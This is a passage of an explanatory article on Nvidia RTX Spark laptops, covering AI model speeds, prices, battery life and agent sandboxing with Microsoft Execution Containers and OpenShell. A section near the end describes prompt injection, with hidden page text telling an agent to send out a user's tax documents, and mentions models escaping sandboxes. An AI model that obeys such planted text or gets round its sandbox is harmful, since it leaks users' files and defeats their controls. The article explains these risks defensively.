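Speculative decoding applies a similar idea to a single request. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking eight tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the GPU spends most of the time reading weights in either case. The large model keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one it rejects, and replaces that one with its own.

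This is how Nvidia could measure 28 tokens per second with Qwen3.8-27B on a Surface Laptop Ultra, and 84 with Bolt, when the simple limit is 17. Both figures are from a coding benchmark, and code was the most predictable text Nvidia tested. Bolt gained an average of 5.7 tokens per pass on code, but only 3.7 on ordinary writing. If each pass takes the same time, Bolt would produce about 55 tokens per second on ordinary writing.

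### Can it run a 120-billion-parameter model?

Nvidia said in June that RTX Spark can run models of 120 billion parameters. This is true if the machine has far more than the minimum memory and the model is a mixture of experts.

At 16 bits per weight, a model with 120 billion weights needs 240GB, so it has to be compressed to fit. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an Nvidia technical report, covers versions at 4.8 to 4.9 bits per weight, which works out to 72 to 74GB. The length of their answers was within about 2% of the 16-bit model's. Answer length affects speed because a compressed model that needs more tokens to reach an answer loses some of the time it saves.

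A model of that size fits on a 128GB machine with plenty of room, but not on a 64GB one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, is more compact at about 60GB, according to Tom's Hardware, but that is still more than the 58.8GB StorageReview could use on a 64GB GB10. The smaller N1X supports at most 64GB, so the claim can apply only to the larger version.

Speed depends heavily on the type of model. On a DGX Spark, Nvidia measured 55 tokens per second with GPT-OSS-120B, which is faster than most people read. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 12 billion active parameters (Nvidia, 2026), which would limit it to about 37 tokens per second without a draft model. A dense model with 120 billion parameters would also load, but it would generate fewer than four tokens per second.

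Nvidia also promised a context of up to 1 million tokens with such a model. This fits in memory if the model's KV cache is small. Super has eight attention layers, like Bolt, so a million tokens would add about 8GB of cache at 16 bits. If it had 88 such layers, the cache would need 90GB and would not fit beside the weights.

Reading that much text takes a long time, however. The DGX Spark processed GPT-OSS-120B prompts at 1,725 tokens per second, and at that rate a million tokens would take nearly ten minutes. Nvidia measured that rate with prompts of only 2,048 tokens. Attention requires more arithmetic per token as the text grows, so the real wait would be longer, and longer still on a laptop with a lower power limit. Software can keep the cache for follow-up questions about the same text, so the user would normally wait that long only once.

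## Which laptops can be bought, at what price, and how do they hold up as laptops?

Six RTX Spark laptops began shipping on October 16, 2026, one from each launch maker. TechSpot's *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* lists them with most of the prices below. *Planning to buy an RTX Spark laptop?* (Hunt, 2026) gives the exact price of the Dell, the most expensive of the six.

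| Laptop | Screen | Starting price (US) | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASUS ProArt P14 | 14-inch, OLED | $2,599.99 | On preorder by October 9 |
| ASUS ProArt P16 | 16-inch | $3,400 | October 16 |
| Dell XPS 16 | 16-inch | $3,799 | October 16 |
| HP OmniBook X 14 | 14-inch | – | Not among the October 16 models |
| HP OmniBook Ultra 16 | 16-inch | $3,200 | October 16 |
| Lenovo Yoga Pro 9n | OLED | About $3,000 | October 16 |
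| Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra | 15-inch, 4K mini-LED | $2,599.99 | October 16 |
| MSI Prestige N16 Flip AI+ | 16-inch | $3,300 | October 16 |

HP changed its launch model. In June, Manila Bulletin's *Every confirmed NVIDIA RTX Spark laptops announced at Computex 2026* (2026) listed the OmniBook X 14 as HP's entry among the first RTX Spark laptops, but in October HP instead shipped the larger OmniBook Ultra 16.

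The ProArt P14's release date is less clear. GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* reports that it is on preorder at Best Buy and gives October 16 as the release date for RTX Spark laptops in general, but TechSpot's list for that day doesn't include the P14.

The entry price is $2,599.99, which Microsoft's product page lists for the cheapest Surface, though a figure of $2,399 has also circulated. The closest thing to a discount was a trade-in offer, advertised to MacBook owners as worth up to $1,000. It ran until November 23 in the United States and Canada and required buyers to send in a working computer.

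Starting prices are a poor guide to which maker is cheapest, because the chip and memory can differ. The two $2,599.99 laptops use the smaller N1X. A Surface with the larger N1X and 32GB of memory costs $3,699.99, only about $100 less than the cheapest Dell.

### What more memory costs

The table lists Microsoft's prices, as reported in Gizchina's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra Is Here With 128GB RAM and RTX Spark* (2026) and Windows Central's *Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark preorders are live*. Each row adds one upgrade to the row above, so readers can separate the cost of memory from the costs of storage and the larger chip.

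| Surface Laptop Ultra | Price | Cost of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 24GB memory, 512GB storage, smaller N1X | $2,599.99 | – |
| 24GB memory, 1TB storage, smaller N1X | $2,999.99 | $400 for storage |
| 32GB memory, 1TB storage, smaller N1X | $3,299.99 | $300 for 8GB of memory |
| 32GB memory, 1TB storage, larger N1X | $3,699.99 | $400 for the chip |
| 128GB memory, 1TB storage, larger N1X | $5,899.99 | $2,200 for 96GB of memory |

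Memory accounts for $2,500 of the $3,300 price difference between the cheapest and most expensive of these models. Going from 24GB to 32GB costs $37.50 per gigabyte, although part of that pays for Windows 11 Pro, which replaces the Home edition on models with 32GB or more. Going from 32GB to 128GB costs about $23 per gigabyte.

Microsoft also sells 48GB and 64GB versions. At those two rates, a 64GB model with the larger N1X would cost roughly $4,400 to $4,900, though this is not a listed price.

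For local AI, the advertised entry price is misleading. The $2,599.99 laptop has slightly too little memory to run Qwen3.8-27B in its usual compressed format alongside Windows. The cheapest 32GB Surface that Gizchina lists costs $700 more. "Up to 1 petaflop" applies only to the larger N1X, so that performance starts at $3,699.99. A model with 120 billion parameters needs the 128GB version, which costs more than twice the entry price.

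Windows Central recommends the $3,699.99 version as the starting point for most advanced users, which is reasonable for a mix of creative work and games. For someone who mainly wants to generate text locally, memory matters more than the chip, because extra GPU cores do little for decode speed and a language model that doesn't fit in memory won't run properly.

Buyers also need to choose the right amount of memory when they order, because Microsoft describes the Surface's storage as upgradeable, but not its memory.

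### The memory shortage

GamesRadar+ blames the high prices on the large amount of memory in these machines and on the shortage that has pushed up memory prices in 2026. This is plausible because even the cheapest RTX Spark laptop has 24GB of memory.

In June, PetaPixel's *Microsoft’s New Surface Devices Arrive With Much Higher Prices* (2026) reported that prices had also risen significantly on the ordinary Surface models, which use Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 processors rather than an Nvidia chip. The new Nvidia chip therefore can't be the only reason Surface laptops are expensive. But the Qualcomm models also had new processors, so their higher prices don't show how much of the increase was due to memory.

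The $23 per gigabyte is the price Microsoft charges buyers. Laptop makers usually add a large margin to memory upgrades, even when memory is cheap. Without knowing Microsoft's costs, nobody can tell how much of the $2,200 price difference is due to the shortage, or how far the price would fall if the shortage ended.

### The 128GB Surface sold out

The most expensive Surface in the table went out of stock within days of preorders opening. The Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu reported this in *Készlethiányos a Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra* (2026) on October 12, four days before the first deliveries. According to Wilson's *Top‑spec Surface Laptop Ultra goes out of stock during pre‑orders*, the other versions remained available, and Microsoft gave no date for new stock.

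The sellout is weak evidence of how popular RTX Spark is. Microsoft had not disclosed how many it made or sold, and Wilson cites a suggestion from Wccftech that the initial stock was small, in which case a few hundred orders could have emptied it. The Surface that sold out was the only one able to run the 120-billion-parameter models in Nvidia's advertising.

### Size and build

The Surface Laptop Ultra is just under 18 millimetres thick and weighs just under 4.5 pounds (about two kilograms), according to Wilson in *Microsoft announces Surface Laptop Ultra with Nvidia RTX Spark*. The thinnest laptops in the RTX Spark range are 14 millimetres thick and the lightest weigh three pounds, according to Nvidia.

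The Surface has more ports than most thin laptops: three USB-C, one USB-A, HDMI, an SD card reader and a headphone jack. One of the USB-C ports holds its charging cable magnetically. The screen supports touch but not a pen. Its advertised brightness of 2,000 nits is a peak for HDR video, measured on a tenth of the screen. It is dimmer in ordinary use.

TechSpot reported that a tester named Fouquin, who obtained a Surface prototype in July, praised its construction and especially its keyboard. He also found faults in the screen's dimming, HDR and touch input, but the prototype was not the finished product. After the launch, *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers* (Endicott, 2026) found that the first reviews praised both the speed and the designs.

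### Does the battery last all day?

Microsoft says the Surface's battery lasts for up to 15 hours of video playback or 12 hours of web browsing. Twelve hours would cover a working day, so if that figure is accurate, "all-day battery life" is a fair claim for light use.

Microsoft ran both tests in September on pre-release laptops with the larger N1X and 64GB of memory. It set the screen to 150 nits, which is comfortable indoors but dim in a bright room. One test played a 1080p film until the battery ran out, the other kept loading twelve popular websites in several tabs, and neither involved an AI model.

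The GPU in the related GB10 chip has to stay on during video playback, which heise online noted as a weakness. If the N1X has the same design, it uses extra power during video, but the Surface's battery still lasts longer for video than for browsing, which is mildly reassuring.

Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, gives a more modest verdict on the platform, calling its battery life "decent".

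The idle power draw of Fouquin's prototype varied with the version of Nvidia's drivers, the software through which Windows controls the chip. With drivers from November 2025, the laptop drew 7 to 8 watts. With the developer preview drivers that Nvidia released in July, it drew 12 to 23 watts, depending on the power setting.

That difference determines whether the laptop lasts all day. Airlines generally restrict batteries above 100 watt-hours, so few laptops have a bigger one. A 100 watt-hour battery lasts 12 hours only if the whole laptop averages about 8 watts. At 12 watts it would last just over eight hours, and at 23 watts just over four, with the laptop idle. Microsoft's September figures are therefore possible only if its test laptops used much less power than Fouquin's did with the preview drivers.

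### Running AI on battery

The Surface barely slows down when unplugged, whereas many gaming laptops slow down sharply. Fouquin measured the same performance on battery as on mains power. In Microsoft's own August test of 20 benchmarks, the laptop kept an average of 99.6% of its plugged-in score, and 95.6% in the worst case. Because these two separate tests on pre-release machines agree, this is one of the better-supported claims about the laptop.

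Running constantly at full speed, the chip alone would drain a 100 watt-hour battery in an hour and a quarter at 80 watts, the highest power limit a laptop maker can set, or in about two and a quarter hours at 45 watts, the lowest. The screen and other parts would shorten both times.

These estimates assume the heaviest use. The chip may draw less than its maximum power during decode, and it can idle between questions in an ordinary chat. A laptop running an agent continuously for an afternoon will still need a charger. The Surface comes with a 140-watt charger, which can supply the chip's maximum of 80 watts and leave up to 60 watts for the rest of the laptop and for charging the battery.

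### Heat and noise

All the power the chip uses becomes heat, and a thin laptop needs fast fans to remove it. Microsoft says the Surface Laptop Ultra's cooling system can handle up to 2.5 times as much heat as those in earlier Surface Laptops. The Shortcut's *Surface Laptop Ultra hands-on review* reports that Microsoft said the fans were the largest it had put in a Surface. The reviewer thought the laptop at full load was about as loud as a portable fan on its highest setting.

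The smaller ASUS ProArt P14 may be louder. In *I tested 6 RTX Spark laptops for gaming*, a Tom's Guide reviewer played games on six pre-release models in one room and found the P14 the loudest. He liked its design and keyboard but recommended a good headset to drown out the fans.

Both reviewers judged the noise by ear on early machines, so the comparisons are rough, and the makers could still have changed the fan settings before release. Noise may matter more for local AI than for games, because players often wear headsets, while an agent may run in the background for hours as its owner works in the same room.

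### Compared with a MacBook Pro, an AMD machine or a gaming laptop

TechSpot calls the Surface Laptop Ultra expensive even compared with the MacBook Pro, its intended rival, and Chiappetta lists the price premium among RTX Spark's drawbacks. Bowden (2026), in *I've lived with Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra*, reviewed a version costing about $6,000 and considered it nearly the best alternative to a MacBook Pro.

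At that price, Apple has a clear advantage in generating text. A MacBook Pro with the faster M5 Max has more than twice the Surface's memory bandwidth, which raises the bandwidth-based speed limit for Qwen3.8-27B from 17 tokens per second to about 37. The Surface's main advantage is that programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform, can use its GPU directly. That is a good reason to choose it for people who depend on such programs, but much less of one for people who only want to chat with a local model.

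HardverFokusz.hu reports that AMD's Ryzen AI Max 400 chips support up to 192GB of memory, 50% more than the larger N1X. That is enough for Qwen3 235B at four-bit precision, a model Nvidia had to split between two DGX Sparks.

For games, the main alternative is a conventional laptop with a separate Nvidia GPU. GamesRadar+ notes that $2,599.99 is about the usual price of one with an RTX 5070 Ti, which is a step above the RTX 5070 that Nvidia compares the RTX Spark chip to. An RTX Spark laptop is thinner and its GPU can use far more memory, but buyers should not expect more gaming speed for the money.

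## What software runs AI agents on these machines, and what can the agents touch?

An agent on an RTX Spark PC consists of a model and an ordinary program, such as Hermes or OpenClaw, that connects the model to files and tools. The model cannot open files itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request to read a document. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the user stops it.

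The agent program runs on the PC, but the model may run in a data centre. If it does, the text of any file the agent opens normally goes there too, so installing an agent on an RTX Spark machine does not by itself keep anything private.

### One task from start to finish

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, an October 2026 post from Microsoft, uses the example of a coding agent updating a website. The site's owner would first install an agent. At launch, according to Gibson, Nvidia offered guided setup for GitHub Copilot, Hermes, OpenClaw, Perplexity, Pi and WorkBuddy. The owner might pick Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research that can keep running in the background.

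Hermes then needs a model. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt is an obvious choice on a machine with 48GB or more, because a coding agent reads many files and needs room for a long context. A 24GB laptop needs something smaller. Rastogi describes the LFM3 models from Liquid AI, which suit narrow jobs such as sorting an inbox or routing support tickets. One has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is probably too few for rewriting a website.

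The third step is to decide what the agent may access. In Microsoft's example, the agent needs to read and write files in the website's code folder and run the tools that build and test the site. It may also need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs, but it should not be able to change them. The agent gets no access to anything else on the PC.

The agent's model first requests a list of the files, then reads the relevant ones, writes a new version and runs the build. If the build fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. Microsoft worries that the quickest fix may be to change the live server's settings, which could take the whole site down. If those settings are read-only, Windows blocks the change whatever the model writes, and the model gets another error message. It must then find a different solution or report that it is stuck.

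Finally, the owner has to check the result, because limiting what an agent can touch doesn't make its work correct. Local models still fail often, as Bolt did in both Nvidia's and Bartlett's tests, so the best jobs for a local agent are ones whose results are quick to check. For example, the owner can easily see whether a website builds, or verify a list of investment fees if every figure comes with a file and page number.

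### Which agents run wholly on the PC?

Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi can each run entirely on the machine if the user chooses a local model and gives the agent no online tools. An agent that searches the web still sends its search terms over the internet, even if its model is local.

All three can also use cloud models. In Hermes, Nvidia's Switchyard can choose between local and cloud models for each task. Nvidia's OpenShell documentation includes a tutorial on connecting Pi, a small coding agent, to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to cloud models from many companies.

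GitHub Copilot relies mainly on cloud models. According to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft planned an experimental October preview of "hybrid intelligence" for Windows, which uses a GitHub technology called HydraFusion to route tasks.

Delgado (2026), in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, calls Perplexity's Portable Computer a "local agent platform". This means that the agent works locally, but not necessarily that every model it uses runs locally too. Nvidia's launch release lists WorkBuddy without explaining where its model runs or what confines it.

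| Agent | Where the model can run | What can confine the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Mainly cloud | Execution Containers, in the command-line version |
| Hermes | Local, cloud or both | OpenShell, since October 28 |
| OpenClaw | Local or cloud | Execution Containers, or OpenShell through NemoClaw |
| Perplexity | Not clear from Nvidia's description | OpenShell, in a beta due in early December |
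| Pi | Local or cloud | OpenShell, if the user sets it up |
| WorkBuddy | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |

The last column has changed a lot since the laptops went on sale. Nvidia announced OpenShell in Hermes 12 days after the October 16 launch. Perplexity was among the launch agents, but its OpenShell beta for Windows was not due until the first week of December. Buyers who installed an agent on launch day may want to check whether a newer version confines it better.

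### Microsoft Execution Containers

A Windows program can normally open nearly any file its user can open. This is convenient for a word processor, whose developer decided in advance what it would do. An agent is riskier because its model writes new commands for each task, and nobody has reviewed them.

Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, let a developer list the files and network addresses an agent may use, and Windows blocks the rest. The agent cannot change the list to give itself more access. A developer can put the whole agent in a container, or only the riskiest part, such as the code the model writes.

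Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two kinds of container. The lighter kind, process isolation, runs the agent in the user's own Windows environment but blocks access to files and network domains outside an approved list. It starts quickly, which suits coding agents that run many short commands. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot uses process isolation.

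Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows account and session. This prevents the agent from seeing the user's desktop, reading the clipboard or sending fake keystrokes to the user's programs, which a badly behaved program could otherwise do. Windows also records the agent's actions under the agent's account, so it is possible to tell later whether the agent or the user deleted a file.

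In June, Microsoft said the first release of this stronger separation would support only non-interactive sessions, which have no desktop for the agent to work on. An agent that has to click through a program on the owner's screen would have to run in the lighter kind of container or without one.

Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* explains that MXC is a kit for software developers, not a product people buy. An RTX Spark laptop with the latest version of Windows therefore does not confine an agent whose developer has not adopted MXC. Millward reports that Microsoft will "soon" let IT departments manage the containers on company PCs through Intune, its device-management service.

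### Nvidia OpenShell

OpenShell is a free, open-source program that runs an agent inside a sandbox, a closed environment with its own rules. On Windows, Nvidia built it on MXC. OpenShell adds ready-made controls for agents that run all day, so developers do not have to design their own.

Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the most detailed account of these controls, but it describes how they work on Linux. The Windows version has to enforce the rules by other means, so some details may differ. Owners of some RTX Spark laptops can also install Linux. Delgado announced experimental versions of Ubuntu and Omarchy on December 1.

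OpenShell's controls cover four areas.

| Area | What OpenShell does by default on Linux | Can the user change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Blocks every outgoing connection that is not on a list | Yes |
| Files | Lets the agent write to its working folders, read system folders and open nothing else | No |
| Programs | Runs the agent without administrator rights and blocks operations that could help it escape | No |
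| Models | Sends requests to the chosen model without showing the agent the password for it | Yes |

Each entry in OpenShell's network list names an address and the programs that may contact it, so allowing a coding tool to download updates from an address does not give every other program in the sandbox access to it. OpenShell also records a digital fingerprint of each program when it first connects. If the program is later replaced, the fingerprint no longer matches and OpenShell blocks the connection.

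An agent also cannot access other devices in the home unless the user adds those devices to the list. Without that permission, it cannot look through the files on a network drive or change the router's settings.

Nvidia emphasises that the file rules are enforced by the operating system's kernel, the core that every program depends on, and that nobody can change them while the sandbox runs. No instruction to the agent can loosen them, and even the user has to create a new sandbox to do so. This is sound design, but by default the sandbox still starts if the kernel does not support the file rules or OpenShell cannot open one of the folders in the policy. It then runs without those restrictions and records a serious warning in its log. A stricter setting makes the sandbox refuse to start in these cases, which is safer for anyone with sensitive files on the same machine.

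Nvidia offers a package for OpenClaw called NemoClaw, which configures OpenShell for the user. According to Nvidia, it blocks access by default in all four areas and adds controls on who can connect to the agent.

### What the user has to approve

When an agent in OpenShell tries to contact an address that isn't on the allowed list, OpenShell blocks the connection and asks the user whether to allow it. An approval lasts until the user deletes the sandbox, so a hasty approval can leave a connection open for months. OpenShell doesn't ask about file access, because those rules are fixed from the start.

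With MXC, by contrast, a developer or an IT department writes the policy, and the user sees only the questions the agent's developer has chosen to ask. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* says human confirmation "can remain part of the workflow" for sensitive actions, which leaves the decision to the developer. Two agents that use MXC may therefore differ in whether they ask before sending an email.

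An agent that asked permission for every action would not be much safer, because people stop reading a question they see fifty times a day. The main attraction of a sandbox is that the agent can ask less often. In Delgado's example, a coding agent can edit and test one project without asking at every step, while the rest of the system stays closed. The owner has to decide carefully and correctly at the start what the agent can touch, because that decision replaces hundreds of later approvals.

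By default, OpenShell checks only which address a program contacts, not what it sends there. A user can add finer rules, such as letting the agent read from an online service but not delete anything. These rules are easy to set up wrong because they start in audit mode, in which OpenShell records a forbidden request but still allows it. The user has to switch to enforce mode to block such requests.

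Nvidia recommends starting in audit mode, so that a mistake in the rules doesn't stop the agent from working. This makes sense for a developer who reads the logs, but a home user could easily write a "read-only" rule, never open the log and believe the rule was working. An installer may choose stricter settings on the user's behalf, so it is worth checking which mode an agent uses.

### What neither of them prevents

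An agent with permission to edit a folder can also ruin everything in it. In the website example, the agent could ruin the site's code, though not the live server. The only real protection is to keep earlier copies that the agent can't change, either as backups or in a version-control program.

Prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a web page or an email, is a harder problem. A model processes the user's request and the page as one stream of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material to work on. Someone can therefore put an instruction on a page, perhaps in white text on a white background, for any agent reading it to find the user's tax documents and send them somewhere. Running the model locally does not help, because a local model processes the same text.

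OpenShell limits the damage from such an attack. If the agent follows hidden instructions to send the documents to a stranger's server, OpenShell blocks the connection because that server isn't on the list. The agent also can't send files from the tax folder if it has no access to that folder. Nvidia says this reduces the attack's "blast radius", but doesn't promise to stop the attack.

A useful agent usually needs some way to send information out. Nvidia warns in its manual that an agent could leak files, passwords or past conversations through any address it is permitted to reach. An agent that sorts email can leak a document by emailing it, and a coding agent can publish one on the site where it is meant to publish code. It is safest not to give one agent all three of private files, text from strangers and a way to send data out. This rules out some of the most attractive uses, including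 an inbox assistant that answers messages without supervision.

Microsoft says Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, provides real-time protection against prompt injection. It doesn't say how many attacks Defender catches, so users should treat Defender as an extra layer and still restrict the agent.

Sandboxes can also have flaws, and Microsoft acknowledged in June that language models are getting better at escaping from them. For riskier work, the company was still planning containers based on tiny virtual machines, which use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of the PC.

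There is little independent evidence of how well either product withstands an attack. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security tools, confirms that OpenShell hides passwords from agents and logs every decision to allow or block something, but it describes the software without testing it against a break-in. It also lists recent changes. Version 0.1.6 added a basic precaution on October 27, 11 days after the laptops went on sale. OpenShell's gateway, which manages the sandboxes, now won't start unless the user has set up a way to verify who is connecting. Version 0.1.7 followed a week later and replaced some components that had known vulnerabilities.

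LeMagIT's *Avec OpenShell, Nvidia applique la logique « zero trust » aux agents IA* (2026) judged that the cost and the effort of managing OpenShell in companies seemed high. A person with one PC avoids most of that work but still has to decide what goes on the list.

On November 10, Nvidia announced that it was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software, so more outsiders may soon examine the code. Barkley (2026), in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure*, says the organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it.

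### Agent skills

A general-purpose agent does not automatically know how to operate a particular program. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with small scripts, that covers which commands the program accepts and when to use them.

Nvidia provides skills for three of its own products. Broadcast cleans up the sound and picture from a microphone and webcam, RTX Remix adds modern lighting to old games, and Omniverse is a set of software libraries for building and simulating 3D scenes. In Gibson's two examples, an agent uses Broadcast to adjust the effects during a live stream or to process a batch of recorded clips. Processing recorded clips is the better use of an agent, since the owner can check them before anyone else sees them.

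Agents can also combine programs from different companies. Walker reports that at Adobe's MAX conference, Nvidia had Hermes use Photoshop and ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video, to turn visitors' sketches into animations. Nvidia prepared the demonstration, so it is a poor guide to how often the agent would fail on someone's own project.

Each skill gives the agent one more thing to control. A skill is also text that the model reads and follows, so a skill from an unknown source can contain harmful instructions, as a web page can.

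### Transcribing recordings locally

On October 28, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, an open-weight model that turns recorded speech in 40 languages into text. It can also label the speakers, translate the recording and answer questions about it, such as which decisions a meeting reached. Developers usually need several models to do all of this. Rastogi reports that it ranked first on Hugging Face's public leaderboard for speech recognition, and second among open-weight models in tests by Artificial Analysis.

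Recordings of meetings are often confidential, which is one of the more convincing reasons to run a model locally. At release, however, most RTX Spark machines did not have enough memory for the model. Its 30 billion parameters need 60GB at 16 bits each, too much for a 64GB machine that also has to run Windows. Nvidia promised smaller, quantized versions "soon". In Nvidia's NVFP4 format, the weights would need about 17GB and fit on a 32GB laptop, but not comfortably on a 24GB one.

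Only about 4.3 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token, so it should run fairly quickly on the N1X once it fits in memory.

### Sharing the GPU with other programs

An agent running in the background competes for the GPU with the program its user is working in. Since the October 28 update, a setting in the Nvidia App lets users either prioritise that program, for example during a game, or give the agent more of the GPU so that it finishes sooner. The setting works only if hardware-accelerated GPU scheduling is on in Windows.

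This should help most when both programs need the GPU's arithmetic units, as a game and an image generator do. It may do little for memory-heavy CPU work, which barely sped up when Zhang and Ma restricted the model's share of the GPU. Someone who compiles code while an agent is writing may still have to pause the agent.

### PAIR: one machine for the whole house

PAIR, short for Personal AI Router, lets computers on a home network use each other's processors for AI. Nvidia introduced it on September 3 as a free, open-source tool for Windows, Linux and macOS (Moon, 2026, *NVIDIA's PAIR lets you use idle PCs for AI computing tasks*). An old laptop with 8GB of memory can send a question over the home network to an RTX Spark machine, which runs the model and sends back the answer, so the question doesn't leave the house.

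*Nvidia PAIR verteilt Anfragen, nicht Modelle* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that PAIR sends each request to a single machine, where it stays until it is finished. That machine therefore needs enough memory for the whole model. PAIR cannot combine two 64GB laptops to run a 120-billion-parameter model that is too big for either one, although its name and marketing can easily give the impression that it can.

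Nvidia's method for splitting one model between machines is for the DGX Spark, which has a fast network chip for the purpose. Delgado reports that users can now link up to eight DGX Sparks.

PAIR helps when several requests arrive at once, either because several people are using AI or because an agent has split a job into parallel tasks. A machine answers each request more slowly when it handles several together, so spreading them over two or three machines that can each hold the model would shorten the wait. PAIR doesn't answer a single request faster than the best machine in the house could on its own.

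When Nvidia announced PAIR, the software was at version 0.1.1, released a week earlier, and Cornelißen found it immature. A household that relies on PAIR also has to leave the RTX Spark machine on, which is easier with a desktop than with a laptop that its owner takes to work.

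## How fast do the laptops run AI models in independent tests?

Reviewers who tried RTX Spark laptops around the October launch were impressed by how well they ran AI models. A laptop with the larger N1X chip should generate about 13 tokens per second with Qwen3.8-27B in the common Q4_K_M format. StorageReview measured that speed on a compact desktop with the same chip, according to Voltgrid News. Speculative decoding should raise the speed to as much as about 28 tokens per second, which Nvidia itself measured on a Surface Laptop Ultra.

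### What the launch reviewers tested

Most of the early tests used expensive versions of the laptops. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* covers the top version of the Surface, which its reviewer brought home from a briefing. He found it impressive for local AI but less impressive for games. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* also covers the top version, and its headline calls the chip "a beast, but not at everything".

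In *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, Killian (2026) called the $6,229 HP laptop outstanding for local AI. It cost nearly twice as much as the 32GB model. Chiappetta rated the platform's AI performance class-leading. TechRadar's *I've been testing Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* recommends it for people who want to write code with AI while travelling.

Jon Peddie Research's *First look at the Asus ProArt P16 powered by Nvidia’s RTX Spark* (2026) describes a 64GB version of the laptop with the larger N1X, priced at $4,399.99. The firm praised the hardware, especially the GPU, but thought some specialised Windows on Arm software still needed work.

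Nvidia supplied that P16 before the launch, and the Surface reviewers also had their laptops before the public could buy one. A shop-bought laptop with the same chip and memory should perform similarly. New drivers are unlikely to change the results much, because TechSpot reports that Fouquin's Surface prototype ran at a similar speed with drivers from November 2025 and July 2026.

The test results are a less reliable guide for buyers of cheaper versions, which may have the smaller N1X and too little memory for the models that impressed reviewers. The launch-day articles are also a weak guide to long jobs, such as an agent that runs for an hour, because these depend on how well the laptop stays cool. Windows Central's agreement with the companies let it publish speeds on October 15, but not battery life or temperatures.

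### How fast they generate text

The table gives decode speeds for one request at a time. Only the first two rows are from laptops.

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface Laptop Ultra | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 84 | Nvidia |
| Surface Laptop Ultra | Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | Nvidia |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X, an RTX Spark desktop | Qwen3.8-27B | 13.1 | StorageReview |
| DGX Spark | GPT-OSS-120B | 55 | Nvidia |
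| DGX Spark | Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | Nvidia |

The laptop appears to be twice as fast as the desktop when running Qwen, almost certainly because Nvidia used speculative decoding and StorageReview did not. Nvidia says that multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, and other optimisations together double the speed of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter models, which matches the gap.

Nvidia's figure of 28 tokens per second for Qwen applies to code. Bolt generated about a third fewer tokens per pass on ordinary writing than on code. The same drop would slow Qwen to about 18 tokens per second on an email or a report.

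Even 13 tokens per second is roughly 10 English words per second, which is faster than most people read. But users wait much longer for an answer if the model reasons at length first. Generating 3,000 tokens of reasoning takes nearly four minutes at 13 tokens per second and a little under two minutes at 28.

A laptop should come close to the desktop's 13.1 tokens per second because decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth rather than power. Windows does not seem to slow the model down. StorageReview ran the same model at 11.0 tokens per second on a Dell GB10 desktop with Linux, slightly slower than on the ASUS with Windows. The comparison is rough because StorageReview gave the prompt and answer lengths for the Dell but not for the ASUS.

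A larger model can run faster than a smaller one if it is a mixture of experts, like GPT-OSS-120B. LMSYS (2025) tested a DGX Spark with two popular programs for running models, SGLang and Ollama. The machine could run both GPT-OSS-120B and the dense Llama 3.1 70B, but LMSYS considered such large models suitable only for prototypes and experiments. Smaller models ran much better, especially with several requests at once. LMSYS also warned that the software was immature and that later versions might be faster, so large models may be more practical on a 2026 laptop than they were in this test.

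### How long before the answer starts

The wait for the first token depends on prefill, the stage when the model processes the prompt. A laptop's lower power limit matters more here than when the model is generating text. Nvidia measured 1,725 prompt tokens per second with GPT-OSS-120B on a DGX Spark. It estimates that the compact desktops are up to 15% faster than the laptops. With the full 15% gap, a laptop would process about 1,500 prompt tokens per second.

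| Prompt | Roughly equivalent to | Estimated wait with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | A few pages | 1.4 seconds |
| 8,192 tokens | A long article | 5.5 seconds |
| 32,768 tokens | A short book | 22 seconds |
| 131,072 tokens | A full-length novel | 87 seconds |

The estimates for the longest prompts are too low because they leave out the extra work each token requires in a long text. All four estimates are for a laptop running at its full 80 watts, so a laptop with a 45-watt limit would take longer.

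Whether reading the prompt or writing the answer takes longer depends on the job. If Qwen3.8-27B reads 8,192 tokens and writes 1,024, reading takes about 442 trillion operations (two per token for each of its 27 billion weights). GB10 performs about 100 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a laptop might need five seconds. Writing the answer at 13.1 tokens per second takes 78 seconds. A faster GPU would hardly shorten the total, but speculative decoding could halve it.

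For summarising a long report, by contrast, the same calculation gives at least a minute to read 100,000 tokens and about 40 seconds to write a 500-token summary. The N1X's arithmetic speed is an advantage for this kind of work, and the laptop's power limit matters to buyers.

### Images and video

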